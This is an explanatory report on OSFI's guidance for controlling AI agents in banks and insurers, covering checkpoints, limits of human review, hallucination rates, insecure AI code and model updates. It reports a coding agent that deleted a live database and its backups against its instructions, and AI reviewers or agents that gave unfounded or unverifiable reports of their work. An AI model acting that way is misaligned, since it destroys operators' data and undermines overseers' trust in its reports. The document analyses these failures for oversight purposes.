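Suppose the refund agent handles 1,200 complaints a day and takes five actions on each, which makes 6,000 actions. Of those, 800 are refunds, and 60 of the refunds are above $500. To check an action with care, a reviewer opens the transaction record, finds the bank's rule and compares both with the agent's request. If this takes four minutes and the reviewer can spend six hours a day on it, she can check 90 actions. All these figures are invented, but they show how much depends on where the bank puts the checkpoint:

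| Actions that need approval | Approvals a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 6,000 | 67 |
| Every refund | 800 | 9 |
| Refunds above $500 | 60 | 1 |

If the bank required approval for every action but hired only one reviewer, she would have 3.6 seconds for each. Most of the actions are look-ups that move no money, so she would also be focusing on the wrong actions.

With the checkpoint at $500, she needs four hours for the large refunds. She can use the other two to check a random sample of 30 of the 740 smaller refunds after the agent has paid them. If 2% of the smaller refunds are wrong, the sample has about a 45% chance of including at least one on a given day, and about 95% over a five-day week. The bank would probably discover a persistent fault within a week, but by then the agent could have paid about 75 wrong refunds.

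A $500 limit on single payments also leaves a gap, since an agent could still send one customer three refunds of $240. The harness needs a cap on each customer's total as well. Some actions need a checkpoint even though no money moves, such as emailing a customer's records to an outside address, because the bank can't get the records back.

The FSB describes similar controls for agents that handle transactions, especially those involving customers' funds. They include requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and denying the agent direct access to the payment system so that a person must carry out the payment.

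### How well people catch an agent's errors

Experiments published in 2026 give reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that a reviewer with four minutes will recognise an error she sees.

Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another set standing rules in advance, and a third had an AI model do the reviewing. Yan's figures imply that the first group approved roughly 40% of the overreaching actions.

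Standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The AI reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the standing rules did, but slightly less than people asked to approve each action.

Eighteen requests is a light load, so fatigue probably explains little of this. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, even though nobody had asked for them. A bank employee who applies the bank's rules instead of her own preferences might do better.

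*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem in technical work. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. The researchers recorded participants' gaze and physical responses, and whether they found the fault. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the problem, and some misread visible evidence of a defect. A refund of a plausible amount to the wrong customer would be just as hard to notice.

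Better displays may improve oversight less than hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a log of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A bank that measured only speed and staff satisfaction would miss this lack of improvement in accuracy.

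These results complicate the case for closer supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while the agents work. That would let people stop a bad action in time, but the step-log study suggests they might still not recognise it.

None of these experiments tested bank employees checking payments under rules they know well, so Yan's 40% is not an estimate of how often a bank's reviewers would fail. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, notes that most controlled research on oversight relies on artificial tasks and indirect measures. Still, people missed errors in three quite different settings, so a bank should not take a recorded approval as proof that someone caught any errors.

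### Responsibility without control

One objection to human oversight is that a reviewer can be blamed for decisions she didn't really control. The clearest example is the employee with 3.6 seconds per action. Her name appears in the log beside every approval, so her manager can point to it when a wrong payment is discovered. The log may make her position worse if it records what she approved but not how little time she had.

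Regulators have heard similar doubts. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported on warnings that industry participants had given the Bank of England. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

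People usually reply that institutions can limit checkpoints to actions with serious consequences. OSFI already suggests checkpoints for "high-risk" and "high-impact" actions and human oversight for "material or high-impact decisions". In the invented example, this limit cuts the reviewer's approvals from 6,000 to 60 and gives her four minutes for each.

That deals with the shortage of time, but Yan's participants had only 18 requests and still approved about 40% of the actions that went too far. If three of the 60 large refunds were wrong and the reviewer missed errors at the same rate, about one would get through each day. A second approver would reduce the miss rate from 40% to 16% if the two people's errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because both people would see the same plausible request.

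A checkpoint is more useful if the reviewer works from the bank's own records instead of the agent's summary and can refuse a payment without being penalised for the delay. The bank also needs to check whether she catches errors. The FSB suggests investigating cases in which reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A bank could also add refunds it knows are wrong to the queue, block the actual payments, and count how many she rejects.

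If she misses many of them, the process may be at fault, and the manager who set the limit and decided how many reviewers to hire should answer for it. The FSB writes that "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring, but it does not say which individuals. OSFI would address its findings to the bank, which would then have to decide who was at fault. The reviewer is in a much better position if the bank named the agent's owner and recorded that person's responsibility for limits and staffing before anything went wrong.

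## Whether AI outputs and data can be relied on

The second heading of OSFI's July bulletin, "Maintain information and decision integrity", covers the accuracy and privacy of a bank's records. Accuracy matters, for example, when a reviewer checks a refund against those records. OSFI is concerned that generative AI can produce false output, which an agent may then act on, and that it can leak confidential data.

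### False output and leaked data

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on its training and the prompt. This process doesn't guarantee that the text is true. OSFI warns that hallucination is a particular problem when the data is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, as much of banks' data is. If one policy document gives customers 60 days to dispute a charge and another gives them 90, the refund agent's model may output either number, or 75, in the same confident tone.

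OSFI says data can leak through prompts, outputs, logs, third-party providers and users. For example, an employee might paste a client's mortgage file into a public chatbot. An internal assistant with access to every customer's file might include one customer's balance in an answer about another. Copies of both exchanges may remain in the logs and with the supplier that runs the model. The bulletin gives no figures on how often any of this happens.

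An agent can turn a false output into a data leak. If the model outputs the wrong email address, for example, the agent could send a bank statement there. OSFI names data leakage as one possible result when agents act on faulty outputs.

### How errors build up over a long task

Small error rates matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent takes many steps. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 20 steps all go right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A 20-step task would therefore contain at least one error about 33% of the time. For an error rate p and n steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

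| Steps in the task | No checks | Checks fix half of errors | Checks fix nine in ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% | 9.5% |

Errors at different steps are rarely independent. If the model misreads a complaint at the start, the look-up, the rule search and the refund may all go wrong too. If the average error rate is still 2% per step, this clustering means that fewer tasks contain an error. The share of 20-step tasks that go wrong can range from 2%, if the steps always fail together, to 40%, if no task contains more than one error.

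Clustering can also hide a high error rate on hard tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard and has an 11% error rate per step, while the rest have a rate of 1%. The average is still 2%, and about 25% of all 20-step tasks contain an error, compared with 33% if every step had a 2% error rate. But about 90% of the hard tasks contain an error. A bank that tested its agent only on easy tasks would expect errors in about 18% of tasks and would greatly underestimate the rate for hard ones.

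The result also depends on how the bank measured the 2%. If it is the error rate for steps where every earlier step was correct, the chance of at least one mistake stays at 33% even when one mistake leads to more, because later mistakes don't affect whether a first one occurred.

Checks along the way can reduce the figure a great deal, but only if they aren't prone to the same mistakes as the model. A second copy of the same model, reading the same contradictory policy, may well make the same mistake. A program that compares the refund with the transaction database uses different information and is more likely to catch it. A check at the end of the task could catch just as many errors, but by then the agent may have sent the money. Some errors are harmless, such as searching the wrong folder before trying the right one, because they don't cause a wrong refund.

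### How often models guess when they don't know

The 2% is an invented figure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a narrower measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Its test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including business, law, health and software engineering, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model answers every question once, without tools.

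Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 10 wrong answers and declines the other 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of the questions wrongly.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

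These rates are lower as shares of all the questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the other 52%, and only about 2% of its responses were wrong answers. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combined with its 50% hallucination rate, that score implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. Opus 5.5 therefore gave more correct answers than Argon, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. A bank whose agent can pass a case to an employee might prefer Argon despite its fewer correct answers, because it more often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

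The figures also change quickly, and not always for the better. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's November figure was nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's in October. After launching Astra, OpenAI also revised some of the results it had published for the model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

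These numbers don't measure how often a model would make mistakes on a bank's tasks. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly, so the remaining ones are harder than much of what a bank's customers ask. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a bank can connect its system to account records and current policies. For both reasons, the test probably overstates the problem. But each question requires only a single fact, while a refund agent has to find the right rule, apply it to the customer's case and take the correct action.

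### Tests on financial tasks

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a test that resembles a bank's customer service much more closely. An agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 documents on products and procedures, and uses tools that change a database of accounts. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the card's transaction history mean the agent should cancel it instead. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the correct state. The 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest requires 33.

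The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try. No model completed more than 13.4% of them four times in a row. If every task had been equally difficult, a model with a 25.5% success rate would have completed only about 0.4% of them four times in a row. The models' successes were therefore concentrated in tasks they could do repeatedly, like the easy cases in the invented example above.

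Scores have risen since. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same framework, is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. The newest models may do better still, because Artificial Analysis now lists the benchmark among its older evaluations. On financial analysts' research tasks, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 19 November 2026 with 69.5%, which means even the best model failed about three in ten.

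Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the harshest results in *FinCosmos*. They asked four AI agents, and one model without tools, to design investment strategies for a simulated investor and calculate how each strategy would have performed in the past. The investor had a specific strategy in mind but revealed its details only when asked. The agents had to find their own market data and avoid using information from after a set date. Programs then checked the data and recalculated the reported results.

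None of the 150 sessions passed. In the 120 sessions run by the four agents, only 25 produced the strategy the investor wanted. In 15 of those, the agents also kept to the permitted data, and in 14 of the 15 they did not let later prices influence earlier trades. In none did the list of trades reproduce the returns the agent had reported. Most of the agents' sessions failed because they did not find out what the investor wanted, and the rest because they did not produce figures that anyone could verify, so checks would have been most useful at those two points. The failure rate varied by step, whereas the simple formula assumes it is constant.

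The simulated investor was satisfied in 23% of sessions, all of which failed a program's check. Cao and colleagues call this a "silent failure", because nothing crashes and the report looks as convincing as a correct one. Using another AI model as the judge did not solve the problem, since the checks assigned to a language model would have accepted 11% of the sessions, all of them faulty.

These tests are demanding, and no bank had adapted the general-purpose agents to its own work. In FinCosmos, one serious fault failed a session, and an agent that could remember earlier feedback eventually learned all ten tasks. A bank can also restrict its agent to simple cases. The results are still a good reason to test an agent on the bank's own tasks before relying on it, and to measure its performance by completed cases rather than customer satisfaction.

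### Controlling what goes in and out

Four of OSFI's six measures under this heading concern data. One is to apply data classification and provenance controls. Classification means labelling data by how sensitive it is, so that software can, for example, keep anything marked "confidential" out of a chatbot. Provenance is a record of where data came from, and lineage is a record of what happened to it afterwards. With these records, the bank could see that the 90-day limit comes from a draft it never adopted and keep the draft away from the refund agent.

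OSFI also suggests restricting inputs to trusted and approved sources. This keeps out unreliable web pages and makes prompt injection harder. The restriction can't be absolute, because the refund agent has to read the customer's complaint, which nobody at the bank has approved. The bank can treat the complaint as a claim to check, and take the date and amount of the charge from its own transaction records.

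However, a model can still make mistakes when it has good sources. In one version of their test, Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only about 40% of the tasks. Those models are now several generations old, but the result suggests that finding the right document is only part of the difficulty, because the model also has to apply several rules correctly to one customer's account.

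The third measure is to prohibit the use of sensitive data in public or unapproved AI tools, which addresses the case of the employee with the mortgage file. The ban is easy to introduce, but it probably works only if employees have an approved tool that meets their needs. Without one, they may use a personal phone, where the bank can't see what they do.

Finally, OSFI suggests monitoring prompts and outputs for anomalies and policy breaches. A program can block a prompt that contains an account number, but it may miss one that describes a client in words. Monitoring also creates a risk, because a bank that stores every prompt makes another copy of its customers' data. OSFI lists logs among the ways data leaks, so the logs need a deletion date and the same access limits as the original files.

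### Can an agent's output be "only an input"?

The other two measures OSFI suggests are treating AI outputs "as inputs to decision-making rather than definitive outcomes" and supporting human oversight of material or high-impact decisions with documents that show how AI contributed to them.

A bank can easily treat AI output as an input to a decision when the AI advises a person. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the American bank BNY about a transfer that hasn't settled, when it is the middle of the night in New York. A software agent can read the email and pull the records. If an employee then decides what to do, the agent's work is an input. If the agent sends the money again by itself, its output is the decision, even if the bank's policy calls it an input.

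Banks are moving towards AI agents that take actions. In December 2026, BMO was promoting agents for servicing customers' cards, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). Because OSFI reserves approval checkpoints for high-risk and high-impact actions, it probably does not intend to rule out every agent that acts immediately, though its measure would do so if taken literally.

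A more workable test is whether a person or program can still reject the model's output using information that did not come from the model. A person who sees only the agent's summary does not qualify. When the refund agent's model outputs an instruction to pay $240, the bank's program could apply rules that people wrote in advance. It could look in the transaction records for two charges of the same amount from the same shop on the same day, and confirm that the bank hasn't already refunded one. If any condition fails, the program refuses the payment.

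Such rules can't cover everything. Two identical charges may be a duplicate or two real purchases, and the records may not show which. The bank can ask the customer, send the case to an employee or accept a small loss. It can also refund the customer provisionally and take the money back if the shop proves that both purchases were real. None of these options helps if the agent has leaked customer records.

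### Explainability and audit

OSFI lists limited explainability and auditability among the key risks. An output is explainable if someone can say why the system produced it, and auditable if someone can later reconstruct what happened and check whether the output was right.

An auditor who asks why a traditional scoring system refused a loan can put the applicant's income and debts back into the formula and see which one lowered the score. A large language model's output depends on billions of numerical settings that no one can read as reasons, and the same request may produce a different output the next time. Any explanation the model generates may be as wrong as the original output.

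A bank can still make the system auditable by saving, for each refund, the complaint, the model version, the documents the agent retrieved, every tool request and the final payment. An auditor can then use those records to establish that the agent used the draft policy with the 90-day limit, even if nobody can explain why. The programs in FinCosmos likewise caught false returns by recalculating returns from the list of trades, which didn't require knowing how the model had produced the false figures.

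This approach works best when there is a correct answer to compare with. A refund is usually right or wrong, but a decision to refuse a small business a loan may rest on a judgement about its prospects. If an AI-written summary influenced the loan officer, the auditor needs to know what the summary contained, what else the officer read and why she agreed with it. The documentation OSFI suggests would help, provided the officer writes down her reasons at the time, because reasons she reconstructs a year later are much weaker evidence.

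### What Guideline E-23 adds

OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, due to take effect on 1 May 2027, covers model risk, which is the risk of financial, operational or reputational harm from how an institution designs, develops, deploys or uses a model. OSFI released the final text on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm DWW, so it predates both 2026 bulletins.

The 2027 version is much broader than the 2017 one, which was for deposit-taking institutions and, as DWW notes, covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new version applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign firms, in proportion to their size and risk. OSFI excluded pension plans. The definition of a model now covers AI methods and anything else that applies assumptions or statistical techniques to input data to generate results. The refund agent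 very probably qualifies as a model, since OSFI includes a model's autonomy among the factors in its risk rating.

Under the guideline, the bank would identify the agent as a model, name an owner and give it a risk rating. If the risk is more than negligible, the bank adds the agent to an inventory that records its version, data sources, approved uses and known limitations. People independent of the developers review whether the agent works as intended, and an authorized person approves its use. After launch, the bank monitors the agent against set thresholds and keeps a plan in case it fails. Agents with higher risk ratings are reviewed more often and need approval from someone more senior.

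The July bulletin also suggests testing and clear ownership, but it does not mention risk ratings for individual models or independent review. It does not mention bias either, although in E-23 OSFI expects institutions to understand and manage biases in the data behind a model. A refund agent could be accurate on average and still refuse too many claims from customers who write in imperfect English.

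E-23 is also more specific about explainability. OSFI expects institutions to set requirements that vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers, so the bank could accept less explanation for a $20 refund than for a refused mortgage. OSFI also expects reviewers to check that a model's outputs are "appropriately explainable". It accepts that some models are black boxes and asks institutions to consider alternative controls for them.

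OSFI consulted the industry before publishing the final *Guideline E-23* and responded to comments in an accompanying letter. Some respondents asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left that decision to institutions, which should rate a model by how they use it. The same language model could therefore need little oversight when it summarises meeting notes but a full review when it approves refunds.

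OSFI conceded less on models that institutions buy from suppliers. Respondents wanted a grace period to validate a supplier's update after putting it into use. OSFI declined, though it allows limited exceptions under a policy that the institution sets. It also made no allowance for suppliers who refuse to share documentation. This may be the hardest part of E-23 to meet, because the guideline calls for traceable data behind a model, and a bank that rents a language model from a large AI company is unlikely to learn exactly what data it was trained on. For such products, OSFI says institutions should have controls to assess whether the supplier's system "is producing an appropriate response", which probably means testing the outputs.

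The bulletin covers some topics that E-23 does not. E-23 mentions privacy risks and compliance with privacy rules, but gives no specific advice on employees pasting client data into public chatbots or on what someone could learn from an institution's prompt logs.

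## Code written by AI, and AI systems that change

OSFI covers two problems under its third heading, "Controlled software development and changes". Generative AI can write insecure code, and an agent can put that code into live systems. An AI system can also behave differently after someone, possibly at a supplier, updates its model, prompts, data or tools. OSFI gives one list of eight measures for both problems.

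### How often AI writes insecure code

Insecure code often works well in ordinary use. Suppose a coding assistant writes a page where bank staff look up customers by name, and the program puts whatever they type straight into a database command. Normal searches work, but someone who types part of a command instead of a name could make the database return every customer's record. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection.

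In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven popular language models at Carleton University in Canada, imitating how developers use them. All seven wrote vulnerable code, and most of the flaws were of critical or high severity.

In real projects the rate per change looks much lower. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned the code before and after each of 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that carried explicit traces of at least one of five AI coding tools. About 1.7% of the commits introduced a possible security issue, and together they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Some of the issues were risky patterns that nobody could yet exploit. The study had no human-written code for comparison.

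Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, did make that comparison, using 787,562 human-written functions and new versions that AI models wrote from the same short descriptions. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, it had fewer high-severity memory errors than the human code. Most of the models were old, but the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 still wrote code with security findings on about a third of 600 especially difficult tasks.

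Some evidence also favours AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. Another agent, OpenHands, did worse than people. The rate of undone commits is a weak test of security, because a team can only undo a flaw it has noticed.

OSFI attributes insecure AI code to unsafe patterns in training data, but insecure code already in a bank's software may contribute too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure results was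 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder to follow good security practice narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Sun and colleagues chose places where a flaw was known to be possible, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday work. In a second test, on 96 web applications, insecure but unrelated programs in the same project lowered the share of secure, working results by only 3.4 percentage points. Still, a bank with decades of old code has good reason to fix known flaws before asking an agent to extend that code.

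### An agent that deleted a live database

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The system of its cloud provider, Railway, let the agent delete both with a single call. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

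Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Scanning its code would not have helped, because the damage came from a command the agent ran. An approval checkpoint for deletions could have prevented the loss, provided the agent had no other route to the database. Backups that the agent's login couldn't reach would have made the loss much easier to repair.

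### Checks before release

Four of OSFI's eight measures apply most directly to cases like these. Institutions can check AI-generated code for vulnerabilities and breaches of secure-coding rules before release, build security controls into every stage of an AI system's life, place harnessing around agents and monitor what they do, and require approval for high-risk actions.

For the customer look-up page, a scanner could search the code for the dangerous pattern, and an automated test could enter a hostile command in the search box. Someone other than the author would then read the change before approving its release. In Guideline B-13, OSFI already expects institutions to have "control gates" of this kind at each phase of development.

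B-13 also says that the same person should not be able to develop, authorise and release a change. OSFI wrote this rule for human developers, but an agent that writes, approves and releases code would also defeat its purpose. The simplest remedy is not letting the agent that writes the code release it.

### Whether checking can keep pace

A common objection is that nobody can check code as fast as AI writes it. Sun and colleagues report that Google says agents generate 75% of its new code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that mandatory human review of AI-written code becomes a formality, because the code looks right, passes its tests and takes too long to check properly. The experiment described earlier, in which programmers confidently missed hidden defects in an agent's work, supports that concern.

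Monperrus proposes having other agents do the checking. People would still approve high-risk changes and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable, an exception that could cover much of a bank's software. The paper argues for this without new data, but several experiments have tested parts of the idea.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write small Python programs from 26 prompts. A second model reviewed each program, and the first then rewrote it. The number of problems that two scanners found fell by 42%, or by 57% when the first model also saw the scanners' original findings. But 15% to 22% of the rewrites introduced a new kind of problem.

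The 57% may overstate how well the method works, because the scanners that supplied the hints were also used to assess the result. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such techniques, describes a repair method that improved GPT-4's code by 32.7 percentage points when measured by the scanner that guided the repairs, but by only 10.2 points when measured by a different scanner.

A model can fix many security flaws while it is still drafting code, if prompted. *SecReason* (2026) describes a program that scans a model's reasoning for vulnerable drafts and prompts the model to fix them. On tasks where flaws had appeared without the program, the share of secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. The researchers had tuned the detection rules to the test material, so the method would probably do worse on unfamiliar flaws.

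The test most like a bank's situation comes from Airbnb. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) had AI models review the code changes that had introduced 40 real flaws taken from the company's records. With the company's normal prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 52.5% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17.5%. In 12 of its 40 reviews, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening a single file. The models did better when they searched a whole code repository, finding 37% to 71% of 49 known flaws. The researchers did not measure false alarms, each of which takes up someone's time.

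Those models are several releases old. Sun and colleagues asked newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review flawed code they had just written, and the models identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. Without that request, Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in only 11.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A separate review step is therefore worth having, even when the same model does the reviewing.

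AI reviewers solve the problem of volume because they can read every change. But the reviewers in these tests missed between about a quarter and four-fifths of the flaws, so a bank shouldn't rely on one alone. It could combine a reviewer built on a different model with scanners and hostile tests, and save its human reviewers for code that moves money or controls logins. It could also measure how many of its own past flaws the AI reviewer catches, as Airbnb did.

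### Treating models, prompts and data as controlled assets

Sound code can also start to produce different results. In the refund agent, someone might change one line of the prompt from "refund clear duplicates" to "be generous with unhappy customers". The agent would then make different refund decisions, even though the bank's software was the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that changes to models, prompts and reference documents can have this effect without any visible change to the code.

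OSFI's answer is for institutions to treat models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets, subject to their ordinary development and change controls. B-13's definition of a technology asset already includes intangibles such as software and data. Under the guideline, an institution keeps an inventory of its assets. It also documents, assesses, tests, approves and verifies each change made to them in live systems. Editing the refund prompt would therefore require the same process as editing the payment program.

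OSFI also suggests using trusted data sources to train AI models. A bank that rents a model can't choose the supplier's training data, but it can choose the data it uses to adapt the model. If it trains the refund model on employees' past decisions, for example, it should leave out the ones that managers later reversed.

Changes by suppliers are harder to control. Many suppliers let customers request a model by an alias, a name that points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that one alias, "deepseek-chat", went through ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine suppliers in the study also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, so a bank can usually "pin" its agent to one version.

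Pinning helps, but suppliers can still change the filters, hidden instructions or computing set-up around a model. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that let outsiders verify that it was running the system described in its safety evaluation. Suppliers can also introduce faults by accident. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Customers saw no change in the interface they used. For this reason, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running regression tests continuously as well as before each release, to check that what used to work still does.

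### One model update, step by step

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent's model announces a new version and says it will retire the old one in three months. The figures below are invented.

The bank starts with its inventory, where the entry for the agent lists its owner, the supplier, the pinned model version, the prompt, the refund rules it searches and the tools it can use. The entry also lists what else depends on the same model. If the complaints team uses that model to summarise letters, that system needs testing too.

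Next, the bank records the exact combination now in use and creates a second one that differs only in its model. *AI Assurance* rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of change. If refunds then became too generous, the bank would not know which change was responsible.

The bank then runs both combinations on 400 past complaints for which it knows the right outcome:

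| Type of complaint | Cases | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charges | 250 | 236 | 246 |
| Cancelled orders | 110 | 106 | 109 |
| Foreign-currency charges | 40 | 38 | 31 |
| All | 400 | 380 | 386 |

Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%, so a bank that checked only that figure would accept the update. But accuracy on foreign-currency charges falls from 95% to 77.5%. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each type of risk, so that an overall improvement doesn't hide a failure like this.

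*RADE* (2026) proposes another simple measure, the share of requests for which two versions produce different outcomes, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to an employee. If 24 of the 400 outcomes change, the drift is 6%. Staff then inspect those 24 cases, some of which may be improvements. Because a model can respond differently to the same request, the bank should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ in 2% of cases, some of the 6% is probably chance. The measure also misses some errors. If the old version refunds $240 and the new one refunds $24, both count as "paid", so the bank has to check the amounts separately.

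The results go to someone who did not prepare the update. She approves it on condition that employees handle all foreign-currency complaints until the agent passes that part of the test. The record includes her name, the evidence she relied on and the condition she set.

The release begins with 5% of the remaining complaints. If that is 60 a day, one reviewer can check them all. A fault that affects 2% of complaints has about a 70% chance of appearing on the first day and a 97% chance within three days. If the results are good, the bank moves to 25% and then to 100%.

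If the results are bad, the bank switches back to the old combination. Switching back doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, and it works only while the old version is available. Retirement dates can vary by host. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Once the old version is gone, the bank has to fall back on another tested model or its own staff. It therefore has to start testing a replacement well before the retirement date, especially since E-23 has no general grace period for suppliers' updates.

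### Normal, stressed and unusual conditions

OSFI's last measure under this heading is rigorous testing under normal and stressed conditions, including "AI edge cases". In engineering, an edge case is an unusual input near the limits of what a system can handle.

The 400 past complaints mostly test normal conditions. For a stress test, the bank could simulate a shop's payment system charging thousands of customers twice in one afternoon, or make the rule search slow or unavailable. It would mainly check whether the agent stops and passes the case to an employee or pays refunds without having seen the rules. Edge cases might include a complaint in two languages, a partial refund the shop has already made, or a charge on the card of a customer who has died.

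Old cases become less useful as customers and products change, so *RADE* recommends a fresh set of unfamiliar cases alongside the permanent one. The bank also has to run each case more than once. In a small trial with 25 prompts, Chishti and colleagues found that the responses to some prompts passed every check on one run and failed on another. They repeated each prompt three to five times, which is enough to reveal frequent faults but not rarer ones. If an agent mishandles a certain complaint one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. The bank would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, so it would probably reserve that much repetition for cases where a mistake would be serious.

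## What AI agents may access and do

Under the bulletin's fourth heading, "Control AI agent autonomy and access", OSFI suggests that institutions check whether their controls on logins and permissions still work for AI agents. It warns that excessive permissions raise the risk of unauthorised actions, including multi-step attacks that end in stolen data. Suppose an insurer's claims agent reads claim forms and repair invoices, looks up policies in the company's records and can start payments. If something goes wrong, the damage depends largely on which records the agent can access and which payments it can start.

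### Why existing access controls fit agents badly

Insurers built their access controls for employees and fixed programs. A claims employee gets a login with the permissions her job requires, and may go weeks without using some of them. This is usually safe, because she works slowly enough for colleagues to notice trouble and would probably question a stranger's request for other customers' files. A fixed program has no such judgement, but it takes only the steps its developers wrote. If it has permission to read every customer record but no code to do so, the extra permission matters mainly when an intruder takes over the program.

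Neither safeguard is reliable with an agent. The model's output determines the next step, so nobody can list all the steps in advance, and the agent carries them out at the speed of software. Text in a document can also change what the agent does, so the agent may suddenly use a permission it has never used before. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, says in a report on finance that AI systems now work as semi-autonomous collaborators and not only as software tools. OSFI and several banks and insurers took part in that work.

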